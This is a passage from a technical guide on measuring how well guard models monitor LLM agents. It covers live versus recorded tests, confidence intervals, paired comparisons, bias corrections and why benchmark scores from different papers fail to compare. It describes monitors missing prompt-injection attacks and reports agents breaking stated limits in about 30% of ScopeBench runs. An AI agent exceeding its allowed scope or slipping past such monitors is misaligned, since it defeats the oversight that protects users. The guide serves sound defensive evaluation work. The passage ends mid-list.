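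Guards with similar scores on recorded data can also perform differently in use. Zheng and colleagues compared two training methods for StepGuard that had average F1 scores of 81.9 and 82.1 on recorded data. With the live agent on AgentDojo, the second version completed 90.7% of user tasks and the first 85.3%, while attack success was about 1% for both. The separate error rates on recorded data were consistent with this difference, since the second version wrongly flagged 21.6% of safe items and the first 24.7%.

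A guard that does well in one live environment may not do well in another. On AgentDyn, which has longer and less predictable tasks, 9.3% of attacks succeeded with StepGuard, compared with 21.2% without a guard. On AgentHarm, where the user's requests are themselves harmful, StepGuard cut the score for harmful behaviour from 22.8 to 3.4, but the agent completed only 52.8% of harmless tasks, down from 70.9%.

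### Why blocking makes the later labels irrelevant

In a recorded run, each label applies to a call made after a particular history. If a guard blocks a call, the history changes and the agent may make a different call next. The benchmark has no label for that new call because it never happened in the recorded run.

In the example run, if the guard blocks call 3, the email to the outside address, the agent might carry on and email Sarah, try to send the same information through a calendar invitation, or give up and tell the user that something went wrong. The recorded labels for calls 4 and 5 cover only the case where the attacker's email went out. A false alarm also changes the run. If the guard blocks the harmless contact search at call 1, the agent may guess Sarah's address and send a message to a stranger in a run that would otherwise have been safe.

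A guard can make an agent's runs much shorter. Mou and colleagues found that GPT-4o's average run on AgentDojo fell from 6.4 steps without a guard to 3.8 with TS-Flow, which intervened about once per task. They attribute the drop to the agent no longer wasting steps on the attacker's task. This may also explain how an agent can complete more tasks with a guard than without one.

Recorded labels remain valid up to the guard's first flag, because the guard hasn't yet changed anything. An evaluator who can't run live tests can therefore stop scoring each run at that point and record whether the flag fell on a safe call, on a violation, or only after a violation had gone through. This gives a reasonable estimate of how often the guard would interrupt harmless work and how often it would act in time. To find out what the agent does after a flag, the evaluator needs a runtime test with the same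 agent, the same response to a flag and the same feedback as in deployment, and a run without the guard for comparison.

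## How certain a score is, and whether one guard beats another

The guard in the running example caught 40 of 50 violations. Given 50 other violations of the same kind, it might have caught 36 or 43, so 80% is only an estimate of its true recall. A 95% confidence interval shows how rough the estimate is. If somebody repeated the test many times with new violations, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true recall.

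### Counting the violations

For a proportion p measured on n items, the Wilson interval is a good default:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence.

For recall, n is the number of violations, however many safe items the test also contains.

| Violations in the test | Violations caught | 95% interval for recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 8 | 49% to 94% |
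| 50 | 40 | 67% to 89% |
| 200 | 160 | 74% to 85% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 77% to 82% |

The false-positive rate in the example, 57 of 950, has a much narrower interval of 4.7% to 7.7%. Adding 9,000 safe calls would narrow it further but wouldn't change the interval for recall. OpenClawBench's test set has only 25 anomalies, so the 72% recall mentioned earlier has an interval of 52% to 86%.

These intervals cover only the luck of which items ended up in the test. They don't allow for wrong labels.

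### Items that belong together

The Wilson formula assumes that items are independent. Calls from the same run usually aren't independent, since a guard's errors tend to come in groups. Runs built from the same task template also share a setting, tools and often a trap. *AURA-Eval* (2026), for example, derives its 1,249 items from only 152 source runs.

In *ScopeBench*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 security-testing tasks that nobody can complete without breaking the stated limits, and ran each model six times per task. Claude Opus 4.8 kept within the limits in 126 of 180 runs, or 70%. Treating the runs as independent would give an interval of about 63% to 76%. Caldwell and colleagues instead resampled whole tasks, which accounts for similarity between runs of the same task, and got 57% to 82%. That is roughly the interval 54 independent runs would give.

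If every group has m items and ρ is the correlation between items in the same group, the variance is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent items. The ScopeBench intervals imply a ρ of about 0.5.

The method they used is a clustered bootstrap. For a test of 1,000 calls from 200 runs, it works like this:

1. Group the calls by run.
2. Draw 200 runs at random with replacement, so that some runs appear several times and others not at all. Keep every call from each drawn run.
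3. Calculate recall, the false-positive rate and any other score from those calls.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 10,000 times.
5. Sort the 10,000 values of each score. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of the interval.

The evaluator should resample the largest unit that items share. Resampling whole runs is enough when the runs are unrelated, as *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) assumes when it scores single steps. If several runs come from one scenario, the evaluator should resample scenarios instead. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) resamples its 40 scenarios and keeps both versions of each together. The evaluator should also keep ATBench's paired safe and unsafe variants together when resampling.

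The bootstrap fails if the guard catches every violation, because every resample then has 100% recall and the interval has no width. *trajectory-judge* (2026) switches to an exact binomial interval in such cases. If the guard catches all 50 of 50 violations, that interval runs from 93% to 100%, though it again treats the items as independent. The bootstrap also tends to give intervals that are too narrow when only a few runs contain violations. NIST, the US standards agency, has tested a regression model that estimates the difficulty of each item, and found it more efficient than methods without a regression.

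### Comparing two guards on the same items

Guard A catches 40 of 50 violations and guard B catches 34. Their Wilson intervals, 67% to 89% and 54% to 79%, overlap a good deal. But both guards judged the same violations, which McNemar's test takes into account and a comparison of the intervals does not.

| | B catches | B misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A catches | 32 | 8 |
| A misses | 2 | 8 |

The 40 violations on which the guards agree contain no information about which is better. If the guards were equally good, each of the other ten would be as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2, in either direction, is

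p = 2 × (45 + 10 + 1) ÷ 2¹⁰ = 0.11.

A 12-point gap in recall could therefore easily be chance, but 50 violations are too few to rule out a real difference. With 100 violations and the same proportions, the split would be 16 to 4 and p would be 0.012.

The same gap can be much stronger or weaker evidence, depending on how far the guards' catches overlap:

| Caught only by A | Caught only by B | Recall of A and B | Exact p |
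| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 0 | 80% and 68% | 0.03 |
| 8 | 2 | 80% and 68% | 0.11 |
| 16 | 10 | 80% and 68% | 0.33 |

Papers rarely report how many runs each guard alone got wrong. For instance, the two versions of Shang and colleagues' guard made 84 and 96 errors on the same 1,070 runs. If the worse version made all 84 of the better version's errors plus 12 more, the p-value for the difference would be 0.0005. If the two versions shared no errors, it would be about 0.4. Readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth without the verdicts on each run, so evaluators should release them.

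The evaluator should run the test separately on violations and on safe items. Running it on all items together compares the guards' overall accuracy, which mostly reflects how they do on safe items when violations are rare.

McNemar's test also assumes independent items. If A's eight extra catches all came from two runs, the p-value would make the evidence look much stronger than it is. Bootstrapping the difference solves this. Each resample draws the same runs for both guards and subtracts one score from the other. *trajectory-judge* does this for its main comparisons and uses McNemar's test only where every item comes from a different source run.

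*OSGuard* (2026) gives paired intervals of this kind for four guards that check the actions of agents operating a computer. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's accuracy was 16.6 points higher than GPT-5.1's, give or take 5.9. GPT-5.1 led Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 3.1 points, give or take 6.2, so their order is uncertain. The intervals come from resampling individual items, so they would be too narrow if several items came from the same run.

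### Repeated runs and long tables of guards

A guard can also give different verdicts on the same input. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) found that general-purpose models changed 4.0% to 8.6% of their verdicts on identical repeats, while Llama Guard 3 changed none on the one task reported for it. At a rate of 6%, two runs of the same guard would differ on about three of 50 violations. If a new prompt catches two more violations than the old one, the difference may therefore come from this variation rather than the prompt.

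Weng and colleagues ran their original prompt three times on each item and took the majority verdict, which is a sensible way to reduce this noise but doesn't make up for having few violations. With a recall of 80% on 50 violations and a 6% flip rate, the standard error is 5.7 points for one run and would still be 5.1 points after averaging any number of runs. Three runs on 50 violations give less information than one run on 150, so a bootstrap should resample whole items, keeping each item's repeats together.

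When many guards are tested, one of them is likely to score well by chance. If ten guards all had a true recall of 80% and made independent errors, the best of them would score about 88% on 50 violations. Its score would probably fall on a fresh set of violations. Ten guards also make 45 pairs, so at the usual 5% significance level about two pairs would look different even if all the guards were equally good.

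The simplest protection is to choose one comparison in advance, such as the new guard against the one already in use. Otherwise, the Bonferroni correction, which *C2-Faith* (2026) applies to its judges, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 45 comparisons, p has to be below 0.0011. On 50 violations, a guard would have to catch at least 11 that the other guard misses, and more if the other guard catches any that the first one misses.

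Treating related items as independent makes this problem worse. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, simulated eight equally good systems on 400 tasks from 40 software repositories. When they treated the tasks as independent, they wrongly found a difference between at least two systems in 18.8% of trials. Testing by repository, with a correction for multiple comparisons, reduced this to 3.5%. They recommend giving each system a range of possible ranks. On the *OSGuard* intervals, Gemini 3 Pro Preview would rank first and the other three guards would each have a range of second to fourth.

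### Estimating how often an agent commits violations

Guards are also used to measure agents. If a guard flags 9.7% of an agent's calls, the agent's violation rate isn't 9.7%, because some flags are false alarms and some violations go unflagged. As shown earlier, a guard with recall r and false-positive rate f turns a true rate x into a flagged share

y = rx + f(1 − x).

Moving f to the left gives y − f = (r − f)x, and therefore

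x = (y − f) ÷ (r − f).

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which comes from disease screening. It works only if r is greater than f. With a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.94,

x = (0.097 − 0.06) ÷ (0.80 − 0.06) = 5%.

If the specificity were 0.92 instead, the estimate would be (0.097 − 0.08) ÷ (0.80 − 0.08), or 2.4%. A change of two points in specificity cuts the estimated violation rate by more than half. Recall matters less when violations are rare, as the intervals from the running example show:

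| Recall | False-positive rate | Estimated violation rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 67% | 6% | 6.1% |
| 89% | 6% | 4.5% |
| 80% | 4.7% | 6.6% |
| 80% | 7.7% | 2.8% |

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that combines all three sources of uncertainty. If the guard reads n unlabelled calls, and its error rates come from m₁ labelled violations and m₀ labelled safe calls, then approximately

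variance of x = [y(1 − y)/n + (1 − x)²f(1 − f)/m₀ + x²r(1 − r)/m₁] ÷ (r − f)².

If the guard flags 970 of 10,000 new calls, the full method, which adds small adjustments to the counts, gives an interval of 2.8% to 7.3% for the violation rate. About three quarters of the variance comes from uncertainty in the false-positive rate, so labelling more safe calls would narrow the interval, while running the guard on a million more calls would hardly change it. A balanced set of 500 violations and 500 safe calls would measure recall far more precisely than the example's 50 and 950, but it would give a wider interval for this violation rate.

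The formula treats calls as independent. For related items, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a bootstrap. Each round resamples whole groups to get a new flagged rate, draws new values of recall and specificity from their binomial distributions, and applies the correction.

The flagged rate and the error rates must also refer to the same unit. *Catching One in Five* (2026) combines a recall measured on patterns of failure with a flagged rate for single turns, and therefore presents its corrected figures only as an illustration. It also describes a judge that flagged nothing. No correction can estimate a violation rate from that result, because a guard that flags nothing gives the same output whether violations are absent or undetected.

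ScopeBench shows that the correction can depend heavily on which labelled sample supplies the judge's false-positive rate. An automatic check proves some violations, and a judge based on Claude Sonnet 5 reads the remaining runs. The judge's false-positive rate was 34.6% on one labelled sample, which included many runs on which annotators disagreed, and 9.5% on a later sample from the main evaluation. Caldwell and colleagues used the later figure. The earlier one would have given a negative violation rate for six of the eight models, because the judge flagged less than 34.6% of their remaining runs.

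The judge caught all 36 violations in the later sample, but it may have missed others in the full set of runs. Half of the 100 sampled runs were ones the judge had passed, and none of those 50 contained a violation. That result is compatible with violations in up to 7% of the 882 runs the judge passed in total, or about 63 runs. With roughly 238 real violations among the flagged runs, 63 misses would put recall at 79%.

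### Error rates from one agent applied to another

Lee and colleagues point out that the correction still works when violations become more or less common, provided that r and f stay the same. But values measured on one agent may not hold for another, because a guard reads whatever an agent writes and does, and agents differ in how long their runs are and how they go wrong.

In their November 2026 paper, Ameur and colleagues cite figures from AgentRewardBench, a set of web agents' runs that experts labelled as successes or failures. Success is the positive class, so recall is the share of successful runs that a judge labels as successes.

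| Judge | Recall, shortest third of runs | Recall, longest third of runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AER | 84.0% | 18.2% |
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.6% | 47.7% |

When the error rates came from the other agents, the corrected success rates were off by anywhere from +9.7 to −18.6 points. These figures come from an earlier analysis that Ameur and colleagues didn't rerun, and they don't prove that length itself causes the errors. The paper's own contribution is a formula for the bias:

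bias = [x(r_new − r_old) + (1 − x)(f_new − f_old)] ÷ (r_old − f_old).

In the running example, if the guard's false-positive rate rises from 6% to 8% on a new agent, the correction will report a true violation rate of 5% as 7.6%. The new agent's violation rate would then appear about 50% higher than that of an equally safe agent for which the false-positive rate stayed at 6%.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, suggests measuring Youden's J separately for each model and checking whether the difference could be zero. He calls this check necessary but not sufficient. For example, if recall and the false-positive rate both rise by two points, J stays at 0.74, but the reported violation rate is 2.7 points too high. Comparing recall and the false-positive rate separately would reveal the change.

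Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, tested the practice on real agents. On AgentRewardBench, the average error in the measured gap between two agents rose from 4.3 to 6.7 points after a correction with the other agent's error rates. On SWE-bench Verified, where coding agents fix software faults and tests check the result, the correction increased the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The judges were poor at recognising failed fixes on this benchmark, so J was small and dividing by it magnified every discrepancy. One judge, GPT-6 Sol, accepted 2% of one agent's failed fixes and 69% of another's. The judges generally accepted more failures from the stronger agents, even on the same tasks.

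The remedy that Ameur and colleagues propose is to have people label a random sample of each agent's own runs. Suppose the guard flags 1,160 of a new agent's 10,000 calls, and people check 1,000 calls chosen at random. The sample contains 116 flagged calls, of which 40 are violations, and 884 passed calls, of which 10 are violations. The estimated total is

1,160 × 40/116 + 8,840 × 10/884 = 500 violations, or 5%.

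The calculation doesn't use error rates from other agents. The full method, augmented inverse-probability weighting, can also use features such as the length of the run to predict each label. It then corrects the predictions using the labelled sample, weighting each labelled item by one divided by its probability of selection. Evaluators can therefore check flagged calls more often than passed ones, as long as they record the probabilities of selection.

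In a partly synthetic test with four agents, reusing error rates caused biases of up to 24.5 points and never produced the correct ranking in 250 attempts. With random audits, the bias stayed below 0.3 points. Ameur and colleagues haven't yet tried the method with live judges on real agents.

Li's results support auditing each agent, but suggest that using the judge will save few labels when comparing two versions. With 80 labelled tasks, adding the judge's verdicts narrowed the interval for the difference by 13% on AgentRewardBench and 5% on SWE-bench Verified.

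## Why scores from different benchmarks and papers do not compare

In the main results of Mou and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 has an F1 of 86 on the AgentHarm part of TS-Bench, 25 on the ASB part and 33 on the AgentDojo part. The same people ran the same model with the same prompt template each time. The three parts differ in how many of their calls are violations and in what kind of violations they are. Readers would need the counts of true and false positives and negatives to work out how much each difference matters, and the paper doesn't report them.

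### Rebuilding the counts

Accuracy, recall and the size of each class are enough to recover the counts:

TP = recall × number of violations

TN = accuracy × number of items − TP

FP = number of safe items − TN.

If TS-Bench's "controversial" calls count as violations (strict mode), the AgentHarm part has 525 violations and 206 safe calls. Llama Guard's recall of 81.33% means it caught 427 violations. Its accuracy of 81.53% means 596 correct verdicts, so it passed 169 safe calls and wrongly flagged the other 37. Those counts give an F1 of 86.35, which matches the published figure. F1 is worth recomputing every time, because a mismatch usually means that the scores come from a different set of items.

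| Llama Guard 3, strict mode | AgentHarm | ASB | AgentDojo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Violations caught | 427 of 525 (81%) | 392 of 2,537 (15%) | 77 of 352 (22%) |
| Safe calls flagged | 37 of 206 (18%) | 229 of 2,700 (8%) | 33 of 868 (4%) |
| F1 | 86 | 25 | 33 |
| F1 of flagging everything | 84 | 65 | 45 |

Many papers print accuracy and F1 but not recall. If E is the total number of errors, then F1 = 2TP ÷ (2TP + E), and so

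TP = F1 × E ÷ [2(1 − F1)].

Readers can then calculate the rest from the class sizes. With F1 alone, they can calculate only a range. Recall is at least F1 ÷ (2 − F1), its value if the guard raised no false alarms.

### Class balance and real differences

Setting the prevalence to 50% in the earlier formula for F1 shows what a guard with recall r and false-positive rate f would have scored if half the items were violations:

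F1 at equal classes = 2r ÷ (r + 1 + f).

| | AgentHarm | ASB | AgentDojo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3, published F1 | 86 | 25 | 33 |
| Llama Guard 3, equal classes | 82 | 25 | 35 |
| GPT-4o, published F1 | 85 | 63 | 57 |
| GPT-4o, equal classes | 70 | 64 | 76 |

Llama Guard's scores hardly change when the classes are made equal in size, so class balance explains little of the gap between its score on AgentHarm and its scores on the other two parts. GPT-4o's published F1 is 28 points lower on AgentDojo than on AgentHarm, but with equal classes it would be 6 points higher on AgentDojo.

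Mou and colleagues cite the drop in GPT-4o's score from 84.8 on AgentHarm to 63.0 on ASB as an example of guards getting worse when the attack comes through prompt injection. GPT-4o's recall did fall, from 96% to 60%, but it also wrongly flagged a smaller share of safe calls, 777 of 2,700 (29%) on ASB compared with 161 of 206 (78%) on AgentHarm. Its balanced accuracy therefore rose from 0.59 to 0.66, which means it was slightly better at telling violations from safe calls on ASB.

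The balance of safe and unsafe calls also affects how models rank within a dataset. TS-Guard has the highest F1 on AgentHarm, at 90.2, although it flagged 95 of the 206 safe calls. Llama Guard flagged 37 of them and has the highest balanced accuracy of the eight models tested, at 0.82 against 0.75 for TS-Guard.

Llama Guard does much better on AgentHarm than on AgentDojo because moderation models are trained to judge users' requests. In strict mode, AgentHarm counts every call made for a malicious request as a violation, so a guard could get every label right by judging the request and ignoring what the agent did. This doesn't help in AgentDojo, where the user's requests are harmless. The gap is even larger for Qwen3Guard, which has a recall of 85% on AgentHarm and 2% on AgentDojo.

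*Agent Safety From Within* supports this explanation with an experiment that class balance does not affect. It uses matched pairs of runs, one safe and one unsafe, and measures how often a guard gives the unsafe run the higher score. In some pairs, the scenario and tools are the same but only one run contains harmful content. All three guards ranked more than 70% of these pairs correctly. In the other pairs, the messages and final action are byte-identical, and the runs differ only in that one is missing some information from the description of the tool the agent called. The guards did no better than chance on these pairs.

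*TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of multi-step tool use, suggests that part of the difficulty for guards is reading the record. Guards' scores on it rose with their skill at handling structured data (ρ = 0.79) but had no such link with their resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety training. A guard may therefore score lower on one benchmark than on another partly because the first stores its runs as raw JSON and the second as readable dialogue.

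### Two papers, one benchmark

Zheng and colleagues report an F1 of 71.2 for StepGuard on ATBench, and Jiang and colleagues report 99.4 for RePolicy. These scores do not show that RePolicy is far better, because GPT-5.4, which appears in both papers, also scores much higher in the second (96.8) than in the first (69.8). StepGuard beats GPT-5.4 by 1.4 points and RePolicy beats it by 2.6.

Four models appear in both papers' results on ATBench and R-Judge. All the figures are F1 for violations.

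| | ATBench, Zheng and colleagues | ATBench, Jiang and colleagues | R-Judge, Zheng and colleagues | R-Judge, Jiang and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.8 | 96.8 | 92.4 | 87.4 |
| AgentDoG 4B | 68.8 | 87.9 | 90.0 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 32.3 | 75.8 | 72.9 | 63.1 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 7.3 | 66.8 | 15.7 | 49.7 |

Both papers describe a test on 1,000 ATBench runs. In the first, GPT-5.4 is 65.9% accurate, so it makes 341 errors, including false alarms on nearly half the safe runs. In the second, its F1 score implies only about 32 errors.

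Both papers define F1 the same way, and about half the runs in each are violations, so neither the metric nor class balance can explain the gap.

The two papers prompt GPT-5.4 differently. Zheng and colleagues ask for a rationale of four to eight sentences covering the evidence, intent and consequences, and they add decision rules, including one that sensitive tools aren't automatically unsafe. Jiang and colleagues tell the model to act as a safety auditor and return a short structured answer, without defining "unsafe". Such differences could affect scores a lot, as Weng and colleagues showed by switching from a strict to a lenient policy. The model settings may also differ, since one paper cites the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking and the other gives only the identifier "gpt-5.4".

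But AgentDoG used its own template in both tests, and its scores are still 19 points apart, so the prompt can't be the main reason for that gap. The limit on input length can't be either, because AgentDoG could read at least 16,000 tokens in both tests and the average ATBench run has about 4,000. That leaves the way each team wrote out the runs, or the runs themselves.

The R-Judge scores suggest that the difference comes from the runs. If the second team's set-up made every model look better, it would presumably do so on R-Judge too, but three of the four models score lower there. *Agent Safety From Within* provides a third measurement of AgentDoG on ATBench, a macro F1 of 61.3. This is close to the macro F1 of about 60 calculated from the counts behind the 68.8 in the table, whereas the 87.9 implies at least 86.

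The current ATBench has 503 safe and 497 unsafe runs, but Jiang and colleagues tested on 500 of each. The reviewers who audited ATBench changed four labels from unsafe to safe and one from safe to unsafe, so the set would have had 500 of each before the audit. Jiang and colleagues may therefore have used an earlier release. But five labels can't account for 300 extra errors, so that release would have to differ in some other way as well.

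None of this proves which cause is responsible. Testing it would take little work, because both teams have published their code. GPT-5.4 and AgentDoG would each need four runs, one for every combination of a team's prompt and formatting with a team's file. The results would show whether the scores change with the file, which would make the data responsible, or with the set-up.

Qwen3Guard can moderate either a user's prompt or an assistant's response, and Jiang and colleagues set up its two versions differently. They gave the 8B version the whole transcript as a prompt to moderate, while the 4B version received the user's turns as the request and everything else as the response. On AgentHazard, where every run is a violation, the published F1 scores imply a recall of 30% for the 8B version and 7% for the 4B. The difference could just as well come from the input format as from model size.

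Its F1 score of 7.3 in the other paper is also inconsistent with its accuracy of 53.2%, if both cover the full set of 1,000 runs with 497 violations. That accuracy means 468 errors. With 468 errors, an F1 of 7.3 means the model caught about 18 violations and missed about 479, which is more than the total number of errors. Some runs may have received no readable verdict and been left out of the calculation. Whatever the cause, the 7.3 and the 66.8 are not results from the same test.

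### One name, several datasets

ATBench isn't the only name that covers more than one set of items.

| Name | Items behind the published scores |
| --- | --- |
| ATBench | 500 runs in *AgentDoG*; 1,000 in the current release, 497 of them unsafe; 1,000 in Jiang and colleagues, 500 of them unsafe |
| R-Judge | 564 runs in Zheng and colleagues; 571 in *Safety, or Just Capability?*; 1,242 in Jiang and colleagues |
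| ASSEBench | 762 security runs in Zheng and colleagues; 1,476 runs in Jiang and colleagues; both parts combined in *Agent Safety From Within* |
| HINTBench | 536 runs in the main test by Wang and colleagues, 400 of them unsafe; 709 in Jiang and colleagues, 583 of them unsafe |
| AgentHarm part of TS-Bench | 731 calls in Mou and colleagues; 416 in Zheng and colleagues |
| AgentDojo | 1,220 saved calls in TS-Bench; whole runs collected for *Agent Safety From Within*; tasks for a live agent in runtime tests |

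The R-Judge set with 1,242 runs is more than twice the size of the original release, which had 569 records according to Jiang and colleagues. Two papers can both report correct scores on ASSEBench even if they tested on entirely different runs.

AgentDoG's F1 on HINTBench is 84.3 in one paper and 90.25 in another that uses a larger set of runs. Flagging every run would score 85.5 on the smaller set and 90.25 on the larger one, so AgentDoG did about as well as flagging everything both times. The six-point difference comes from the higher share of violations in the larger set and doesn't show that AgentDoG improved.

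Differences like these can sometimes be undone. Zheng and colleagues left out the 315 controversial calls in the AgentHarm part of TS-Bench and reported an F1 of 82.3 for Llama Guard 3. Mou and colleagues had earlier published 86.4 with those calls counted as violations and 53.1 with them counted as safe. The same guard therefore has three F1 scores on what looks like one dataset. In the rebuilt counts for the earlier test, Llama Guard caught 179 of the 210 unsafe calls and flagged 37 of the 206 safe ones. Those counts give an F1 of 84.0 without the controversial calls, so most of the disagreement between the papers disappears when they score the same items.

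### The same items, tested by different teams

Both teams used all 1,220 calls in the AgentDojo part of TS-Bench. Five released guards appear in both papers, so any difference between a guard's two scores must come from how the teams ran the test.

| | Accuracy and F1, Mou and colleagues | Accuracy and F1, Zheng and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TS-Guard | 91.7 and 86.2 | 91.7 and 83.5 |
| ShieldAgent-THU | 60.9 and 58.9 | 65.2 and 61.2 |
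| Safiron | 71.0 and 52.8 | 76.8 and 56.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 74.8 and 33.3 | 73.0 and 26.1 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 70.6 and 3.2 | 71.1 and 0.0 |

The F1 scores differ by two to seven points. Repeating the test wouldn't remove these gaps, because when Zheng and colleagues ran each guard three times, restarting the software in between, the standard deviation stayed below one point. For ShieldAgent-THU, they found no official prompt and followed the earlier paper's set-up, but the accuracy they measured was still four points higher. One known difference is that the earlier team generated text from its open models with a little randomness, while Zheng and colleagues always took the most likely word.

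TS-Guard's accuracy is 91.7% in both papers, but it made different kinds of errors. In the original test, the guard missed 37 violations and raised 64 false alarms. In the later one, it missed about 96 violations and raised about 5 false alarms, for the same total of 101 errors. Treating the guard's middle rating differently can't explain the change, because that would give 166 missed violations and 7 false alarms. Someone who wanted a guard that rarely misses an attack would draw opposite conclusions from the two tests.

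The scores for these five guards show roughly how much results can vary when only the team running the guard changes. If a new guard scores three F1 points above an older guard's published result, that doesn't show that it is better unless the same team ran both.

### Averages over several benchmarks

Averages across benchmarks have all these problems and also depend on how the benchmarks are weighted. Jiang and colleagues weight their six benchmarks equally, so the 289 runs of OpenAgentSafety count as much as the 2,653 runs of AgentHazard. This is sensible because, if they had pooled all the runs, AgentHazard would have supplied nearly half the violations and none of the safe runs.

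Even with equal weights, some benchmarks affect the average more than others. Flagging everything scores 10 points below a perfect F1 on HINTBench and 33 points below on ATBench, so a guard that closes half the gap gains about 5 points on HINTBench and 17 on ATBench. A sixth of the average also comes from AgentHazard, which can't measure false alarms.

Leaving out AgentHazard, the all-violation set, changes the ranking of the 20 systems. AgentDoG 4B falls from sixth to ninth, behind its successor, AgentDoG 1.5, and GPT-5.4 moves just ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6. RePolicy stays first, though its lead over the best outside system shrinks from 4.0 points to 3.6.

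An average also doesn't show which benchmarks a guard did well on. StepGuard and GPT-5.4, for example, both average 83.0% accuracy on the three whole-run benchmarks that Zheng and colleagues used.

| | ATBench | R-Judge | ASSEBench security | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StepGuard | 71.2% | 89.2% | 88.6% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.9% | 91.8% | 91.3% | 83.0% |

GPT-5.4 scores higher on two of the three benchmarks. StepGuard ties with it overall because of ATBench, and the program that generated the agent runs StepGuard was trained on samples tools and types of risk the way ATBench does. Replacing ATBench with another benchmark could easily have broken the tie.

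It is safer to average recall and the false-positive rate separately, and to include only benchmarks with both violations and non-violations in the false-positive average. Each benchmark's results should appear beside the average, so that readers can see how it changes when they leave one benchmark out.

### Whose runs the guard read

The recorded runs in a benchmark come from particular agents. In TS-Bench, GPT-4o alone produced the ASB runs, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B produced the AgentDojo runs, and those two and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the AgentHarm runs. When a guard's score differs between these parts, the difference may therefore come from the agents as well as from the attacks and the class balance. OpenAgentSafety's runs come from five agents, including GPT-4o and o3-mini.

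Pooled scores make it hard to tell how much this matters for guards, but Li's tests, described earlier, show that judges of task success can be very sensitive to it. Most of the agents in these benchmarks are also now old, and a guard bought today will watch newer ones, which write differently and make different mistakes. An evaluator can separate the effects by having several agents attempt the same tasks and reporting the guard's two error rates for each agent.

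### Training on data that resembles the test

Training a guard on runs similar to those in the test can raise its score. The score then predicts less about how the guard will do elsewhere.

TS-Guard's training data include runs from three of ASB's ten domains, and the test uses the other seven. TS-Guard scored an F1 of 94.8 on those seven, and the next best guard, GPT-4o, scored 63.0. That lead of 32 points shrinks to 14 on AgentDojo and 4 on AgentHarm, neither of which was in the training data. Training on ASB's style of attack probably explains part of the larger lead on ASB, although ASB may also be harder for the other guards.

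Mou and colleagues checked for leakage. They converted each user request and its tool descriptions into a numerical vector, found the most similar training item for every test item, and treated a similarity below 0.9 as no leak (identical texts score 1). Every test item passed, but the average ASB test item had a similarity of 0.78 to its nearest ASB training item, compared with 0.66 for the AgentDojo items. This kind of check finds near-copies but can't detect when the same program generated both sets or the same rule assigned the labels.

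About a fifth of ATBench's runs had tool descriptions very close to some in StepGuard's first-stage training data. Zheng and colleagues removed the training examples that used such tools, 186 out of 3,000, and trained a second model. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 79.2% to 80.9%, so overlapping tools don't seem to explain StepGuard's results. In another experiment, they trained a model on only two of ATBench's eight sources of risk. It was right on 74.9% of runs involving the other six, against 76.8% for a model trained on all eight and 49.6% for the model before training. This is good evidence that the guard learned more than how to recognise particular attacks, but every run came from ATBench.

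The most demanding test holds out a whole benchmark from training. The best detector in *Agent Safety From Within* averaged a macro F1 of 86.2 over six benchmarks when trained on other runs from all six. When each benchmark was left out of training in turn, the average fell to 65.7, and the detector's lead over AgentDoG shrank from 24 points to 5. A company that can label a few thousand of its own runs for training might hope for something like the first result, while one that uses the detector without retraining it should expect something closer to the second.

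Most developers can't hold out every benchmark, but they can test on unfamiliar data. After training StepGuard, Zheng and colleagues selected 100 runs from an NVIDIA dataset and labelled them by hand, half as unsafe. StepGuard judged 82% correctly, AgentDoG 57% and TS-Guard 56%. With only 100 runs, StepGuard's confidence interval is 73% to 88%, and its own developers did the labelling. The gap is still too large to attribute to chance, and this test is better evidence of how the guards transfer to new data than their ATBench scores are.

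RePolicy's 99.4 on ATBench means about six errors in 1,000 runs, which is roughly the number of safe/unsafe labels that the benchmark's reviewers changed. When scores are this high, the remaining differences between guards may reflect how closely each guard matches mistakes in the labels.

### Making a fair comparison

The reliable way to compare two guards is to run both.

1. Choose one release of the benchmark, save the file and count the violations and safe items in it.
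2. Give every guard the same items. Use each guard's own template and, for guards that accept instructions, a shared policy as well, and keep the two sets of results apart.
3. Save the raw answers before converting them to safe or unsafe, so that another conversion doesn't need another run.
4. Calculate the four counts for each kind of violation and each agent, then compare the guards item by item with the paired methods described earlier.
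5. Repeat the test on at least one set that none of the developers trained on or imitated.

Rerunning isn't always possible, for example when a guard isn't public. A reader who has only two papers should first check that the metric, the unit and the class sizes match, then rebuild the counts and see whether they are possible. Next, they should look for a model that appears in both papers. If its score differs by 27 points between them, as GPT-5.4's does on ATBench, a 28-point gap between the papers' own guards is no evidence that one is better. Comparing each guard's lead over the shared model is only slightly safer, because leads shrink as scores approach 100. If the papers have no model in common, their scores can't be used to rank the guards.

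A paper that wants its results to be usable in this way should report, besides the mapping choices listed earlier:

- the exact release of each benchmark;
- which agents produced the runs, with separate results for each if there are several;
- the exact version of each guard, with its reasoning and sampling settings;
- how the evaluator wrote out each run, including which fields the guard could read and what happened to runs that were too long;
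- the four counts for every guard on every benchmark;
- the always-flag baseline beside every F1, including averages;
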